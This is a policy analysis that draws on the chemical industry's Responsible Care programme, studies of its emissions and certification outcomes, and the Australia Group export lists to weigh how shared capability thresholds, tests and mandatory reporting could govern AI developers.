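The American chemical industry tried to regulate itself under far less precise terms. Its trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created the Responsible Care programme in October 1989. An accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984. The share of Americans who viewed the industry favourably fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. According to Jennifer Nash, trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considers untrustworthy, inherently unsafe or lacking in self-control.

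Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices in all. The codes required certain practices but set no targets for results. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), point out that a company could meet this requirement by redesigning its production or by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year. One of the association's board members called its approach to enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", as it could expel members but had never expelled one for breaking the codes.

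#### Whether members improved faster

King and Lenox tested two opposing predictions. One was that embarrassment among peers, new norms and shared expertise would be enough to make members reduce their pollution faster than other companies. The other was that, without penalties, poor performers might join for their reputation and then make little effort.

King and Lenox used the reports on toxic emissions that American law requires from plants above a certain size, whether or not they belong to the programme. The reports covered 1987 to 1996 and came from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit. They then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate, and averaged the scores for each company.

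Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members. In the simpler statistical models, they also improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. The safest conclusion is that members improved no faster than non-members.

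The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, but non-members made faster cuts after 1990 than before, while members continued at about their earlier pace. Someone who looked only at the members might therefore have thought the programme a success. King and Lenox suggest that the programme might have drawn public attention to the companies outside it, in which case it did some good that a comparison of the two groups cannot show. They also caution that their models explain little of the variation in companies' progress, that members might have reported emissions more fully, and that emissions are only one of the subjects the codes cover.

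#### What outside certification changed

In 2002 the industry responded to this research by saying it had replaced the codes with a "modernized management system" and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 every participant in Responsible Care needed third-party certification.

Certification does not appear to have made much difference to pollution. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared emissions at members' plants with those at other plants, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, used data on 1,136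 facilities over the same years to compare the change in accidents at members' facilities after 2005 with the change elsewhere. The average difference was again statistically insignificant. Both studies could have missed a small effect, especially on something as rare as a serious accident.

This may be because the auditors were checking the wrong thing. If a programme requires a management system but no particular level of emissions, a company can pass the audit and pollute as much as before. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King lists impartial evaluation as only one feature of effective programmes, which also discipline their members through pressure from outside groups or the threat of government regulation.

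The American nuclear industry had both. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who credits the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations with reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice gave its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could then do its own inspection. In one case, the commission ordered a shutdown. Besides having this regulator, nuclear power differed from the chemical industry in having fewer companies and less competition between them.

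### How far the conditions carry over to AI models

| Part of a definition | Australia Group | Responsible Care |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Chemical and biological weapons | Environment, health and safety |
| Threshold | Mostly a named item, such as a particular chemical | None for the level of pollution |
| Test | Identify or measure the item | Self-assessment, then outside certification from 2005 |
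| Cut-off | Presence on the list, or a measurement such as 20 litres | None for the level of pollution |
| Consequence | The exporter needs a licence | Possible expulsion |

For AI, the nearest equivalent to a listed chemical is a model trained with more than a stated number of operations, but that figure only identifies models worth testing. Their capabilities still have to be measured. The chemical in a drum stays the same however many times a laboratory samples it, but a capability result depends on the tester's effort and how the test is scored. Whether OpenAI's o1 matched experts on molecular cloning, for example, depended only on the scoring rule.

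Governments could avoid part of this problem by listing a test instead of a capability. Anterola and colleagues' proposed cut-off for cyberattack would fit on such a list because it specifies a cyber range, a token budget and the success required. Members could revise the list as the Australia Group does, but they would have to do so more often, because a cyber range soon becomes too easy for new models, while a precursor remains a precursor for decades.

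A test is also harder to publish than a list. The Australia Group can publish its lists because anyone able to make a weapon already knows the names of most precursors. Governments would have to keep a test's tasks private and publish only its name, procedure and cut-off. That might work for cyberattack, but not yet for biological weapons, which still lack a suitable test.

The Australia Group's membership would be easier to imitate than its lists. The countries that agreed at Seoul to develop shared thresholds can change the law, which companies cannot do. The network of national AI institutes gives some of these countries a place to work on the tests. Only a few countries have leading developers, so a small group that included the United States could cover most of the important models, but it would leave out Chinese developers unless China joined.

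A shared definition would also need a law that could incorporate it. The European Union already has one, the AI Act. In the United States, the Commerce Department can license exports, but no agency has a general power to license a model's domestic release. Congress would have to create that power, which is much harder than adding an item to an existing list.

The consequence is also more expensive. An exporter of a listed chemical usually has to apply and wait, but an AI developer might have to hold back its main product while competitors sell theirs. On Segerson and Miceli's reasoning, a company would volunteer for that only if it thought an even costlier law was likely. It would also want its rivals to face the same limit. The Australia Group's members consult before approving an export that another member has refused, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have reserved the right to consider competitors'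 models when deciding how much caution is necessary.

Responsible Care audits covered chemical companies' own systems, and certification brought no detectable average improvement in plants' emissions or accidents. The audits under the September 2026 accord and the Illinois law could have the same result, because they also hold each company mainly to standards it wrote itself.

The compulsory emissions reports are a better model. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members only because the law made both report the same chemicals to the same agency. AI developers have no equivalent duty, since the state laws let each company choose its own tests and summarize the results. A legislature could require every large developer to report its results on a few common tests, along with the method, the number of runs and the computing budget. It could do this before anyone agreed on a cut-off.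 Researchers could then check whether companies that sign voluntary agreements behave differently from those that do not.
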